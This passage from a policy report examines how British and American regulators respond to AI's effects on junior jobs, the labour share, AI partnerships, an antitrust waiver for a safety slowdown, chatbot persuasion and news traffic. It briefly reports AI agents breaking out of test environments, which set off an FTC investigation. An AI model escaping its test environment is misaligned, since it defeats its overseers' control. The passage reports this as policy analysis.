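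Neither the unit nor the institute belongs to Britain's labour ministry, the Department for Work and Pensions. PoliticsHome reported that when an MP asked in writing about AI's potential impact on employment, the employment minister, Diana Johnson, replied that the department had made "no current assessment", although the government was monitoring the data and planning for several outcomes. In July a new prime minister broke up the technology department and created a Minister for the Future of Work. IFOW's *Building government capacity for the future of work* (2026) welcomed the new post, which the institute's researchers had recommended.

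In the United States, Brynjolfsson and colleagues publish monthly indicators from ADP's records. Labour officials can follow the trend in these indicators, but the records are private, and ADP shares them by agreement.

### Rules for employers and help for workers

California has gone further than most governments in regulating how employers use AI. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the No Robo Bosses Act on 30 September 2026. From July 2027, an employer may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss a worker. If it relies primarily on one, a person must check the decision against the underlying data or other evidence, such as personnel files, and the employer must tell the worker. National Law Review's *California’s ‘No Robo Bosses Act’* points out that the law does not define "primarily relies", so the courts will probably have to. ITPro's *California bans firing by ‘robo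 boss’* reports that the state's labor commissioner, the attorney general and local prosecutors will enforce the law.

The act should help workers who would otherwise lose their jobs because of a faulty productivity score. It does not stop an employer from deciding, after careful human thought, to replace a whole department with software. Newsom had vetoed a broader bill in 2025 that would also have covered hiring.

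A companion law, SB 951, comes closer to covering the junior posts. From January 2027, California employers must say in their layoff notices if AI or other automation is a substantial cause, and list the jobs affected and the type of technology. The state's employment department will publish summaries. The law also creates reporting duties for some employers that stop hiring because technology has reduced their need for staff, according to National Law Review's *California Signs Landmark New AI Workplace Laws on Termination, Layoffs and Surveillance*. These hiring reports address the main weakness of layoff notices. But employers must still identify the cause themselves, so California may receive as few admissions as New York has.

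Labour ministries also help people who have lost their jobs or need new skills. The British government aims to train 10 million workers in AI skills by 2030 and has delivered more than a million courses, according to a ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence*. Training may help graduates compete for the remaining junior posts, but it does not require firms to create more.

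Ministries have far less control over how fast employers replace people. New York's notice period can delay a mass layoff by 90 days, but an employer can leave a post unfilled without waiting. Neither of California's new laws lets an official refuse or slow a replacement. For the junior posts, then, a labour ministry has improving information and some duty to help the people affected, but too little power to pass the coverage test.

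### When wages grow more slowly than the economy

The labour share is the part of national income that goes to workers as pay rather than to owners as profits or rent. A country might have a national income of £100 billion, of which £60 billion is pay. If AI helps to raise national income to £130 billion and total pay to £65 billion over ten years, while unemployment stays at 4%, the labour share still falls from 60% to 50%.

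People will disagree about whether this is a harm. Workers as a group have more money than before, but owners have received £25 billion of the extra £30 billion. A state that depends less on taxing its citizens' wages may also give less attention to what they want.

Britain already has some of the conditions for such a fall in the labour share. The London School of Economics researchers found that productivity had grown by 1.6% a year since late 2024, compared with 0.3% over the previous decade. Sharma notes that private-sector pay excluding bonuses was growing at its slowest rate since the pandemic. If pay lags behind productivity for long enough, the labour share will fall. But the productivity figure depends partly on trusting tax records over the official count of jobs.

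Statisticians can calculate the labour share, and the AI Economics Institute's mandate includes asking whether AI's gains are broadly shared. But no British or American body described so far appears to have a specific duty to act when the share falls, which makes the case a regulatory gap. Labour ministries mostly deal with people who are out of work, underpaid or badly treated, and in the imagined country there may be no more of them than before. A higher minimum wage would help the lowest paid but might do little for the share as a whole. The Treasury could do more, by taxing wages less and profits more, and it has an interest in the matter because national insurance is collected from wages.

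Perhaps that is right, since the division of income between workers and owners, like the trade-off between jobs and growth, is a choice for finance ministers and parliaments, who already influence it in every budget. But a duty to respond could leave that choice with them. Parliament could require the Treasury to report on the labour share each year and say what, if anything, it intended to do. Without some such duty, the share could fall by one percentage point a year for ten years without any minister having to defend the total fall.

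## What competition authorities can see and change

A falling labour share may matter more if most of the profits go to three or four AI companies, which could then gain power over customers, suppliers and perhaps governments. Competition authorities exist to limit one kind of corporate power. In Britain this is the job of the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), and in the United States the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) shares it with the Department of Justice. These bodies can demand confidential documents and block deals or seek court orders against companies, so they have much stronger powers than labour ministries. But they can use most of these powers only when they suspect harm to competition.

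### Three tools and their triggers

Merger control lets an authority stop companies from combining. The CMA can review a deal that brings two businesses under common ownership or control if the target's UK turnover exceeds a threshold or the two together supply more than 25% of some product or service. It then considers whether the deal would substantially lessen competition. Once a deal is complete and its main facts are known, the CMA has four months to refer it for a full investigation. In the United States, companies must notify the authorities before certain large deals, and the authorities can sue to block a deal that may substantially lessen competition. Many deals fall outside the notification rule. The FTC's *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025) cites an earlier study that found five large technology companies had completed 616 deals in about a decade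 without having to report them.

Competition authorities can investigate a market without a merger to review or a company suspected of breaking the law. Under the Enterprise Act 2002, the CMA can start a market investigation if it has reasonable grounds to suspect that a feature of a market prevents, restricts or distorts competition. It can then order changes, including the sale of part of a business, even if nobody has broken the law. Few regulators have a power so well suited to structural problems, although it covers only competition problems. The FTC's power is weaker because Section 6(b) of the FTC Act lets it demand written answers from companies without a specific law enforcement purpose, but it must bring a separate case to change anything.

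Competition authorities can act against abuse or collusion only when they suspect a breach of the law. In the UK, the CMA needs reasonable grounds to suspect that companies have made an anti-competitive agreement or that a dominant company has abused its position. In the United States, the Sherman Act bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. It also bans monopolisation, which means gaining or keeping a monopoly by improper conduct. The Justice Department enforces the act, and the FTC can bring similar cases under its own statute. Dominance alone is not illegal in either country. However, the CMA can now set rules for digital companies with entrenched market power, and it has designated Google's search business for this purpose.

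Even a successful case can take years and leave the company intact. In April 2025 an American court found that Google had illegally acquired and maintained monopolies in online advertising technology. The Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the judge refused the Justice Department's request to make Google sell its advertising exchange. She instead ordered Google to make its systems work with an open industry standard, let publishers export their data and stop favouring its own tools. A case about AI models that took as long might end with orders about products no longer in use.

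### Microsoft's influence over OpenAI

Large technology companies have often invested in AI developers rather than buying them. The investors include cloud providers, which rent out computing power, and developers spend much of the investment renting it. The CMA studied these arrangements in its 2023 and 2024 reviews of foundation models, the general-purpose models on which other AI products depend. It found that partnerships could help developers bring models to market faster but could also be used by established companies to suppress competitors. The reviews led to principles for the industry, including ready access to inputs and enough choice for customers.

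The CMA examined whether its merger powers covered the biggest of these partnerships, between Microsoft and OpenAI. Microsoft had invested over $13 billion in OpenAI, had long been its exclusive supplier of computing power, and held an exclusive licence to most of its intellectual property, but could not appoint a director. The CMA's *Microsoft Corporation’s partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025) explains why these ties were not enough for a merger review.

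British law recognises three levels of control. A company has material influence if it can affect another's commercial policy, for instance by vetoing proposals. It has de facto control if it can determine that policy, and legal control if it holds a controlling interest. The CMA can review a deal when a company first reaches one of these levels or moves to a higher one.

In the CMA's view, Microsoft gained material influence over OpenAI in 2019, when it invested its first $1 billion. The CMA saw no reason to investigate then, because the AI industry was young and OpenAI was not selling anything in Britain. By the time it wanted to investigate, it was too late to challenge the influence gained in 2019, so it had to show that Microsoft had since gained de facto control.

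Events in November 2023 made this seem possible. OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and Microsoft offered to hire him and any staff who wanted to follow. Altman returned to his job within days. But internal documents showed that Microsoft had less than an hour's notice of the dismissal and that OpenAI's own staff did much to reverse it. The CMA called Microsoft "an influential actor, rather than a driver" of what happened.

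The rest of the evidence was mixed. In 2023 OpenAI consulted Microsoft about working with a company whose software competed with a Microsoft product, and the collaboration did not go ahead. But OpenAI later made a deal with Apple, raised money from other investors and, in January 2025, gained more freedom to get computing power elsewhere. In March 2025 the CMA decided that it had no jurisdiction because Microsoft had a high degree of material influence over OpenAI but did not control it. The CMA added that this decision did not mean the partnership raised no competition concerns. Digital rights campaigners criticised the decision, according to National Technology News' *UK competition regulator drops probe into Microsoft-OpenAI partnership*.

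The CMA took 15 months to reach its decision. The law firm Macfarlanes attributes this partly to the volume of internal documents and partly to changes in the partnership during the review. The official timetable in the CMA's *Microsoft / OpenAI partnership merger inquiry* (2023) lists the formal inquiry as opening on 4 March 2025 and ending the next day, because all the earlier work was preliminary.

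The CMA's reading of the law seems reasonable, but it shows how merger control can miss a cumulative effect. Material influence ranges from a modest say in a company's plans to just short of control. An investor can enter that range with a small early stake that attracts no attention, then add money, exclusive contracts and licences for years without reaching the next threshold for a merger review. The CMA could see Microsoft's influence but had no power under merger law to act on it.

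The CMA could still use a market investigation, which can consider companies' strong positions without deciding whether one company controls another. Its investigation of cloud services had provisionally found in January 2025 that Microsoft, Amazon and Google held strong positions in the specialised computing that AI developers need.

### The American study of AI partnerships

In January 2024 the FTC used section 6(b) to demand information about Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. By the time FTC staff published their report a year later, Amazon had publicly committed $8 billion to Anthropic and Google about $2.5 billion.

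The staff found that cloud providers had, to varying degrees, gained shares in developers' revenue, rights to be consulted and access to confidential technical and financial information. At least one provider planned to use its partner's model outputs to train its own models. The staff thought the partnerships could make it harder for developers to switch suppliers and for other developers to get computing power. In 2023, one provider wrote internally that it could not serve a growing number of start-ups that needed short bursts of computing but could not commit to long contracts.

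The FTC staff's report did not find that anyone had broken the law, and the staff said that measuring the partnerships' effect on competition was beyond its scope. Andrew Ferguson, then a commissioner and now the FTC's chairman, voted to publish it because he believed Congress and the public deserved to know how the partnerships worked. But in his *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2025), he objected to its chapter on possible future effects. He thought a quick study of five companies could not support broad conclusions about the industry, and he advised readers to skip the chapter.

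His objection is fair as a point about evidence. It also shows how hard it is for an authority to warn of a problem early. If staff must wait for firm proof of harm to competition, they may learn of a structural change only once it is hard to reverse.

In August 2026, Ferguson described competition between developers of language models as "pretty ferocious", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream* (2026). He was now more worried that existing monopolies in chips, energy and construction could squeeze the developers that depend on them. Asked whether four or five large developers were enough, he would not give a number but said the cost of building a competitive model seemed to be falling.

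The CMA's other inquiries into AI partnerships also led to little. By the time of the FTC report, it had closed its cases on Amazon's and Google's investments in Anthropic and on Microsoft's deal with Inflection, a start-up whose chief executive and other staff Microsoft had hired. When a large company hires a start-up's experts and licenses its technology, the effect can be much the same as a takeover, even though the start-up stays nominally independent.

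### Market power and political power

Market power is a company's ability to raise prices or lower quality without losing so many customers that the change becomes unprofitable. Political power is the ability to influence what governments do, and social power is the ability to influence what people know, believe or can choose. Competition authorities measure market power with prices, market shares and the options open to customers, but they have no comparable method for measuring political or social power.

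Limiting market power may nevertheless limit AI's other structural harms. Monopoly profits can pay for lobbying, and a government that depends on one supplier of AI will find it hard to refuse that supplier's demands. If several companies control the main sources of information, none can easily silence a story. The idea is as old as American competition law. In 1890, Senator John Sherman, for whom the Sherman Act is named, argued that a country unwilling to accept a king in politics should not accept one over the production of necessities.

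However, competition only loosely limits companies' political and editorial power. Five AI companies that compete fiercely for customers can still lobby together against a tax on software, because all of them would pay it. A merger can also leave enough competition while putting a lot of editorial power in the same hands. Skadden's *Quarterly Antitrust Agenda* (2026) reports that the Justice Department let Paramount Skydance buy Warner Bros. Discovery for $110 billion after deciding that the deal was unlikely to harm competition or consumers. The editorial commitments came instead from a group of American states, which secured an independent editorial board for CBS and CNN in settling their own lawsuit, and from Britain's culture secretary, who obtained assurances about Channel 5 News. The states had sued over competition in film and cable television, so the law did not require the editorial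 independence they negotiated.

A more basic problem with relying on competition is that it can speed up structural harms. Suppose an AI system can do the work of a trainee lawyer who costs a firm £45,000 a year. A monopolist might charge £40,000 for the system, and many firms would decide that saving £5,000 was not worth the upheaval. If competition brought the price down to £5,000, each firm would save £40,000 per trainee, and junior posts would disappear much faster. Clients might get cheaper legal advice, and a competition authority would have good reason to call the market a success.

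News could suffer in a similar way. If several companies offer chatbots that summarise articles, each may fear losing users by sending them to a newspaper's website. Readers would get quick answers from whichever chatbot they prefer, but publishers would lose the visits that pay for reporting.

Competition helps workers in some ways. It keeps prices and profits down, so more of AI's benefits reach people as consumers, and a worker with several possible employers can bargain for better pay. But even an authority that fully succeeded in protecting competition would have no duty to slow the loss of junior posts, and Ferguson cited the release of new models almost every week as evidence of healthy competition.

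### The request for an antitrust waiver

That pace was disputed in September 2026. On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay calling for AI companies to slow down. He warned that AI agents might be able to shut down the internet in as little as six months. He wanted the government to mediate discussions between companies "or at least enable" them, and thought it would have to issue a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations".

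Amodei's request makes sense if competition is part of the danger. A company that slows down alone may lose customers and investors to its rivals and have little effect on the overall pace. In July, senior employees of several AI companies had signed a statement about the "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. If every company would slow down provided the others did too, an agreement might solve the problem, but a joint decision to hold back a product is also one of the oldest forms of collusion.

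Good intentions are not a reliable defence in antitrust cases. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court rejected engineers' argument that their ban on competitive bidding protected public safety. A court might treat AI companies differently because the engineers' rule concerned prices rather than catastrophic risk, but a cautious lawyer would hesitate to promise that.

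Within days, Ferguson responded, speaking for himself and without naming Anthropic. He said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" when companies ask for new regulations and an antitrust exemption at the same time, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. Regulation can keep new companies out, and an exemption would let the established ones stop competing with each other. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of Cohere, a smaller AI company, made a similar complaint about rules written by "a small group of commercially aligned companies". His complaint may be right, but he also has an interest in the matter because he competes with those companies.

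OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, also undermined the request by saying that OpenAI had been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks and needed no waiver. The Justice Department had known for months that AI companies were cooperating. In April, its acting antitrust chief said it was monitoring such collaboration, after reports that the same three companies were working together to stop Chinese competitors from copying their models (Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026)).

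Four subscribers to AI services then sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reported their argument that the companies had agreed to a slowdown that would make paid subscriptions less valuable. Their main evidence was that Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had all publicly endorsed Amodei's proposals on the day he made them. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) noted that the complaint also used Amodei's remark that coordination would need a waiver. The subscribers objected to companies slowing down by agreement, not to any company doing so by itself.

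Public endorsements are weak evidence of an agreement, because people can support an idea without agreeing to act on it together. But the suit shows that regulators could offer only limited protection. Guidance from the FTC or the Justice Department can explain when those agencies would sue, but it does not stop private plaintiffs from suing. Reliable protection from private suits would probably require an act of Congress.

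Much of the disagreement is about what the companies would discuss. The FTC and the Justice Department said in 2014 that sharing technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to break antitrust law. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* suggests their statement as a template for sharing information about AI's dangers, but points out that the statement does not settle whether companies may coordinate the pace of development or the timing of releases. A warning that a model has learned to escape a test environment therefore looks fairly safe under existing law, while an agreement to delay the next model by six months does not.

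Former enforcers also doubted the need for an exemption. Jonathan Kanter, who once led the Justice Department's antitrust division, said the law did not prohibit legitimate cooperation on safety. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, Miller argued that companies had more room for joint safety work than the dispute suggested. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) called the request a ruse.

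By October the companies' request had apparently grown well beyond a waiver for conversations. Koenig (2026), in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, reported that they had approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown. This larger request strengthens Ferguson's case for suspicion. The Justice Department offered to meet any company with a concrete concern and was reportedly considering new guidance. By mid-November no waiver had been reported, and contributors to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) were still debating whether existing law was enough or companies needed clearer guidance.

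Ferguson is right that companies should not decide for themselves how much to compete. But rejecting a waiver does not solve Amodei's problem, because each company still has a reason to keep up with the others. A government could set the pace by law, without a private agreement. An antitrust authority has no mandate to do this and can only decide whether the companies may set the pace themselves.

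### What the FTC is investigating

The FTC's own investigation of AI companies in 2026 concerns consumer protection. It began in the summer, after AI agents broke out of test environments, and in October the FTC sent Anthropic and OpenAI legally binding demands for documents (CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). Each demand ran to more than 50 pages and covered safety incidents, safeguards, privacy policies and marketing (The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms*). Later that month the FTC also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives (Asianet Newsable's *US FTC Escalates AI Safety Investigation, Demands Testimony From Anthropic Executives*).

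The legal basis is section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair methods of competition and unfair or deceptive business practices. Unlike the partnership study, this investigation can lead directly to a case against a company. The FTC has used section 5 against companies that failed to take reasonable care of customers' data, and it could argue that a developer was similarly careless with its agents. It could also act if a company advertised safeguards that did not work.

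The section might also apply to some of AI's influence on public opinion. Under a draft policy that the FTC published in July, a company could face action if it promised a neutral chatbot but secretly steered the answers towards a political view, according to Mint's *‘Everyone should be deeply suspicious’*. The offence would be breaking the promise, so a company that openly sold a partisan chatbot to half the country would not commit it.

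Structural harms mostly fall outside the investigation for the same reason. A developer that truthfully advertises a model for drafting contracts is not deceptive. A practice is legally unfair only if it causes consumers substantial injury that they cannot reasonably avoid and that other benefits do not outweigh. The consumer here is the law firm, which is pleased with the product, and the graduate it no longer hires is not the developer's customer.

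## What media and electoral regulators can see and change

Even when AI companies compete fiercely, their products can all change how people get their news and decide how to vote. In Britain, Ofcom and the Electoral Commission, which oversees party finance, have the remits closest to these effects. In the United States, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) regulates broadcasting and telephone services, and the Federal Election Commission (FEC) enforces the law on money in federal campaigns. Lawmakers tied most of these bodies' powers to something identifiable, such as a broadcaster's licence, a platform's legal duty, a campaign payment or an advertisement, but AI can influence voters without any of these.

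### Licences, platform duties and campaign payments

Ofcom has the most power over television and radio, because British broadcasters need a licence. They must report news with due impartiality and may not carry political advertising. Ofcom can fine a station that breaks these rules or revoke its licence. Newspapers and news websites don't need a licence from Ofcom. Neither do social media and search companies, but the Online Safety Act 2023 requires them to protect users from illegal content and children from some kinds of legal content.

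Ofcom (2026) describes its "bias against intervention" in its strategic approach to AI for 2026/27, and explains that it steps in where it has a specific statutory duty. It was the first national regulator to formally investigate Grok, over sexualised images. But a chatbot that gives an adult a lawful opinion on immigration has produced nothing illegal, and its developer has no broadcasting licence that Ofcom could revoke.

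Ofcom has more information than power here. Its surveys found that 54% of adults used AI tools such as ChatGPT, up from 31% in 2024, and it is studying how chatbots' language affects people's trust in them. It also has a duty to promote media literacy, and in June 2026 it made ten recommendations to platforms, broadcasters and streaming services, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Office of Communications adopted recommendations on how to promote media literacy*. Companies don't have to follow them.

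Parties and other registered campaigners must report their donations and spending to the Electoral Commission, which can fine those that break the rules. Online campaign material often has to carry an imprint showing who is responsible for it. The commission does not judge whether campaigners' claims are true, but before the May 2026 elections it began a pilot to detect deepfakes, which are realistic fake audio or video. It wanted to catch material like a 2025 video that falsely showed an Irish presidential candidate withdrawing days before the vote. The pilot monitors what people post online, so it cannot pick up private conversations with chatbots.

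### The American dispute over political advertising

In July 2023 the advocacy group Public Citizen asked the FEC to clarify that an existing ban on fraudulent misrepresentation covered deliberately deceptive AI advertisements. The FEC was still considering this request in May 2024, when the FCC (2024) announced that its chairwoman, Jessica Rosenworcel, had proposed her own rule.

FCC commissioners voted 3–2 along party lines that July to consult on the proposal. According to the law firm Pillsbury, stations would have had to ask political advertisers whether an ad contained AI-generated content and, if it did, tell the audience and note it in their political files. Stations could still have run the ads. The rule would have covered issue ads as well as candidate ads.

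The FCC based its proposal on AI-generated political ads on an obligation to protect the public from deceptive programming, National Law Review reported. The FCC also argued that the FEC does not oversee broadcasters and has no authority over state elections, local elections or independent issue campaigns. Sean Cooksey, then the FEC's chairman, had already warned that the FCC would "invade the FEC's jurisdiction" and "sow chaos", according to Radio World's *FCC Proposal to Regulate AI-Generated Political Ads Gets the Go-Ahead*.

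Brendan Carr, an FCC commissioner, voted against the proposal. Carr (2024), in *Statement of Commissioner Brendan Carr, Dissenting*, argued that it was unlawful and would put new controls on political speech shortly before an election. FIRE, a free speech group, also argued that the FCC lacked the power to adopt the rule.

On 19 September 2024 the FEC declined to write a new rule, choosing instead to apply existing law to specific technologies case by case (FEC, *Artificial Intelligence in Campaign Ads*, 2024). It also issued an interpretive rule confirming that the ban on fraudulent misrepresentation already covered AI. Commissioners Lindenbaum and Broussard welcomed the clarity this gave before the election (*Statement on Interpretive Rule Regarding 52 U.S.C. § 30124*). Cooksey described the rule as non-binding guidance, according to AAPC's *FEC Issues No New Rulemaking in the use of AI*.

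That ban is narrow. A candidate or a candidate's agent may not pretend to speak for an opponent in a way that damages the opponent, and nobody may pretend to speak for a candidate or party in order to raise money. An independent group that made a fake video of a candidate confessing to a crime, without asking for donations, might not violate either part.

The FCC did not issue a final rule before the 2024 election. Carr became its chairman in January 2025, and the proposal does not seem to have advanced since. The law therefore appears to be roughly as the FEC left it.

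The FCC and the FEC both had some claim to regulate television ads for federal candidates, and much of their dispute was about these ads. But according to JD Supra, the FCC's rule would not have applied to digital or streaming platforms, so it would not have covered a deceptive AI ad about a state ballot measure shown on a streaming service. If the FCC was right about the limits of the FEC's authority, the FEC could not have regulated that ad either, and only state law could have dealt with it.

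### How well AI persuades people

Chatbots can change people's political opinions without any advertisement. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with skilled human persuaders in four experiments involving 6,923 people and almost 19,000 conversations. In three of the experiments, people recruited online rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100. They then discussed it by text, typically for about 14 minutes, without knowing whether they were talking to an AI model or a human, and rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI model about a non-political topic.

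AI persuaded people better than any group of humans did. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had paid time to prepare and could win prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters moved opinions by 8.3 points compared with the control group, and AI moved them 4.6 points more. AI also beat professional canvassers by 5.9 points. Among people who had opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to humans, depending on the group.

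AI's persuasive advantage seems to come from the amount of information it supplies. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited AI to similar lengths and speeds, it did no better than debaters they had coached. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones, and people mostly could not tell when a claim was false.

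Most of the effect faded. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues resurveyed 2,782 of the participants, typically ten months after their conversations. AI's effect on this group had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. In the fourth experiment, AI persuaded people to give more of a £1 bonus to charity than canvassers did, but this had no detectable effect on a new donation four and a half months later.

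These results do not translate directly into votes. The participants were paid, and they judged single policies rather than parties or candidates. More importantly, the AI models had instructions to persuade. Ordinary chatbots usually do not, so the experiments are better evidence of what a company or campaign could do with AI than of what chatbots do by default.

Even so, a rough calculation gives a sense of the possible scale. *Chatbot Voting Advice Could Help and Harm Voters. Let's Regulate Accordingly* (Erikson, 2026) reports that nearly 5% of British voters had used a chatbot to help them decide how to vote before the May 2026 local elections. If 5% of an electorate each had one conversation as persuasive as those in the experiments, and every chatbot pushed in the same direction, average support for the policy would be about 0.6 points higher immediately afterwards (5% of 12.9 points),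 but only about 0.1 points higher ten months later. If chatbots pushed in different directions, much of this would cancel out. Nobody yet knows whether repeated conversations would sustain the effect or add to it.

Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that persuasive AI could give power to the companies that build it, because they can decide which positions their models argue for. They also note that cheap persuasion could help small charities and activists compete with richer opponents. The outcome depends heavily on whether the few most popular models favor the same positions.

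### A chatbot with no campaign behind it

Suppose a voter spends several evenings asking a chatbot about rents. It gives her many facts in favour of rent controls, and she decides to vote for a party that promises them. No campaigner paid for the answers, and nobody at the company that runs the chatbot wanted her to reach that conclusion.

The Electoral Commission would have no donation or campaign spending to investigate, and no campaigner to ask for an imprint. The FEC would have little to investigate either, since its rules mainly cover contributions and spending intended to influence federal elections. The ban on misrepresentation would not apply, because the chatbot was not pretending to be a candidate. The FCC regulates stations and telephone calls, so the conversation is outside its remit. Ofcom would find only lawful content and an adult user.

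The Information Commissioner's Office could look at how the company stored and used what the voter revealed about her politics, since data protection law gives political opinions extra protection. The FTC might act if the company had falsely promised that its chatbot was neutral. Neither power is aimed at the persuasion itself. If the company had secretly instructed its chatbot to favour one party, an electoral regulator might be able to treat this as an undeclared donation or as campaign spending, but it would first have to find out about the instruction.

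This case therefore fails all three parts of the coverage test. The company holds the transcripts, and none of these regulators has a duty to look for a change in opinion across millions of conversations or a clear power to order the company to correct it.

However, the voter may not have been harmed. People are supposed to change their minds when they hear good arguments, and the ones she heard may have been accurate. The AI Security Institute found that people learned about as much from looking up political issues with a chatbot as with a search engine. But the think tank Demos found factual errors in 34.1% of chatbots' answers about elections, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Thinktank urges Government to close regulatory gap on "unreliable" AI services*. Some gave the wrong date for election day, and one invented an expenses scandal.

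British law makes it an offence to publish a false statement about a candidate's character, but only if the purpose is to affect the result, so a chatbot's mistake would probably not qualify. Parliament could change this, or require companies to let independent researchers test their models for errors and political slant. It would be much riskier to let a government body decide how balanced a private conversation should be, because the government would have a stake in the answer.

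### Fewer visits to news websites

AI's effect on news websites is easier to measure and has already led one regulator to act. Google's AI Overviews answer many questions at the top of the search page, so users may never visit the websites that supplied the information. In *Google ordered to let publishers in UK opt out of AI search*, Thubron cites a Pew Research Center finding that people were almost 50% less likely to click on a link when an AI Overview appeared.

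Ammon News' *Publishers fear AI search summaries and chatbots mean 'end of traffic era'* reported figures from Chartbeat, an analytics company, showing that visits from Google search to more than 2,500 news sites worldwide had fallen by a third in a year. AI is unlikely to account for all of this fall, and current affairs had suffered less than lifestyle and celebrity stories. Digital Watch's *UK publishers fear Google AI summaries hit revenues* reported that DMG Media, the owner of the Daily Mail, told regulators that click-through rates had dropped by as much as 89%, but this is the company's worst figure and it was asking for help. Publishers surveyed for the Reuters Institute's *Journalism, media, and technology trends and predictions 2026* expected search traffic to fall by more than 40% over the next three years.

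For now, search is a bigger worry for publishers than standalone chatbots. Tobitt (2026) reports in *Publishing trends for 2026* that the use of chatbots for news had not changed in Britain or the United States over the past year.

### What the CMA required of Google

The CMA gained its power to set rules for Google's search business on 10 October 2025, when it designated Google as having strategic market status in general search. Southern (2026) notes in *Google Must Let Websites Opt Out Of AI Search Features In UK* that the designation was not a finding of wrongdoing.

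The CMA set out the first of these rules in its *Publisher Conduct Requirement*, published on 3 June 2026. Google must let publishers keep the content it collects for search out of its AI products. Publishers can withhold content both from training, including fine-tuning (adapting an existing model), and from grounding, in which a model draws on web pages to write an answer. Within search, they must be able to block grounding for a single page or a whole section of a site. Google must also credit sources clearly and give publishers figures on how users engage with their content in AI answers. Under the CMA's *Publisher CR Notice*, Google may not lower publishers' ranking in ordinary search results because they opted out.

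Most of these duties apply from December 2026, and page-level controls must follow by March 2027. Google must report on its compliance every six months for the first year (Mann 2026, *CMA imposes Google publisher AI opt-out*).

The opt-out may help an individual publisher less than it seems. Suppose eight newspapers cover the same story. If one opts out, Google can still write a summary from the other seven, and the newspaper that left loses any visits the summary would have sent it. All eight would have more bargaining power if they opted out together, but a joint boycott by competitors might break competition law. Researchers quoted in University of Exeter's *Reforms to Google's web search dominance could address a "fundamental asymmetry"* doubted that an opt-out would work unless Google used one crawler (a program that collects web pages) for search and another for AI. The CMA considered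 this option but did not require it.

Google also does not have to pay publishers for the content it uses. In January, the CMA planned to wait 12 months before deciding whether to do more to secure fair terms for publishers (*Improving the way Google delivers search services in the UK*, 2026). After Google announced further AI features in May, the CMA said it could bring that work forward. The CMA has a legal duty to keep its requirements under review, so it passes more of the coverage test here than any other body.

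But the CMA's aim is to let publishers make informed choices about how they deal with Google. It hopes this will help keep publishers in business, but newspapers could keep closing even if Google complied with every term. The requirement also covers only Google. ICT Business' *UK Users Are Turning to AI Search* reports that ChatGPT had 1.8 billion British visits in the first eight months of 2025, almost five times as many as in the same period of 2024. If readers take their questions to ChatGPT, the CMA would have to designate OpenAI before imposing similar rules.

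### Media plurality without a merger

Ofcom is interested in the loss of visits because it works on media plurality, which means that people can choose between several independent news sources and no owner has too much influence. It has a duty to maintain enough television and radio providers, and it reviews media ownership rules every three years. A minister can also ask it to assess whether a media merger is in the public interest.

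A House of Lords committee found these arrangements poorly suited to online news. Ofcom asked the government in 2021 to extend the merger test to online news publishers. According to UK Parliament's *The future of news*, this modest change had still not been made three years later, and the government's plans left out news aggregators and other online intermediaries. Merger rules would be a poor response to lost visits anyway. Ministers could ask Ofcom to examine a merger between two struggling regional newspapers trying to save money, but there would be no deal to examine if both closed, even though readers would lose more.

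Ofcom measures how people get their news. Its 2025 survey found that 70% of people in Britain used online news, and that 60% of online news consumption came through intermediaries such as social media and search engines, according to MediaCat's *UK adults spend 61 minutes per day consuming news*. Readers who use intermediaries are much less aware of where a story came from, which makes the survey less reliable. AI summaries that combine several newspapers' reporting will probably make this worse. Ofcom has also found early evidence that people who see AI summaries click on fewer links, but it has no general power to make a search engine send readers to newspapers.

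### Copyright and election news

Copyright owners can stop some uses of their work that a media regulator can't. In December 2024 the government consulted on a plan to let developers train AI on copyright works unless the owners opted out, and Parliament later required ministers to report on the subject. Copyright is poorly suited to AI answers, whatever ministers decide about training. It protects the wording of an article but not the facts in it, so a summary that reports the same facts in new words may be legal. Publishers also have to enforce their rights themselves, and a local newspaper can rarely afford to sue Google. The British Copyright Council's *Tender steps in the right direction* cautiously welcomed the CMA's decision because it gives publishers some control without a lawsuit.

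Voters may lose most in local elections, where a single newspaper might be the only organisation reporting on the candidates. If it closes, AI summaries will have less reporting to draw on. The Electoral Commission can publish the election date and the candidates' spending rules, but it does not count local reporters and has no power to replace them. It also cannot order Google to correct the polling day in an AI Overview, one of the services Demos tested.

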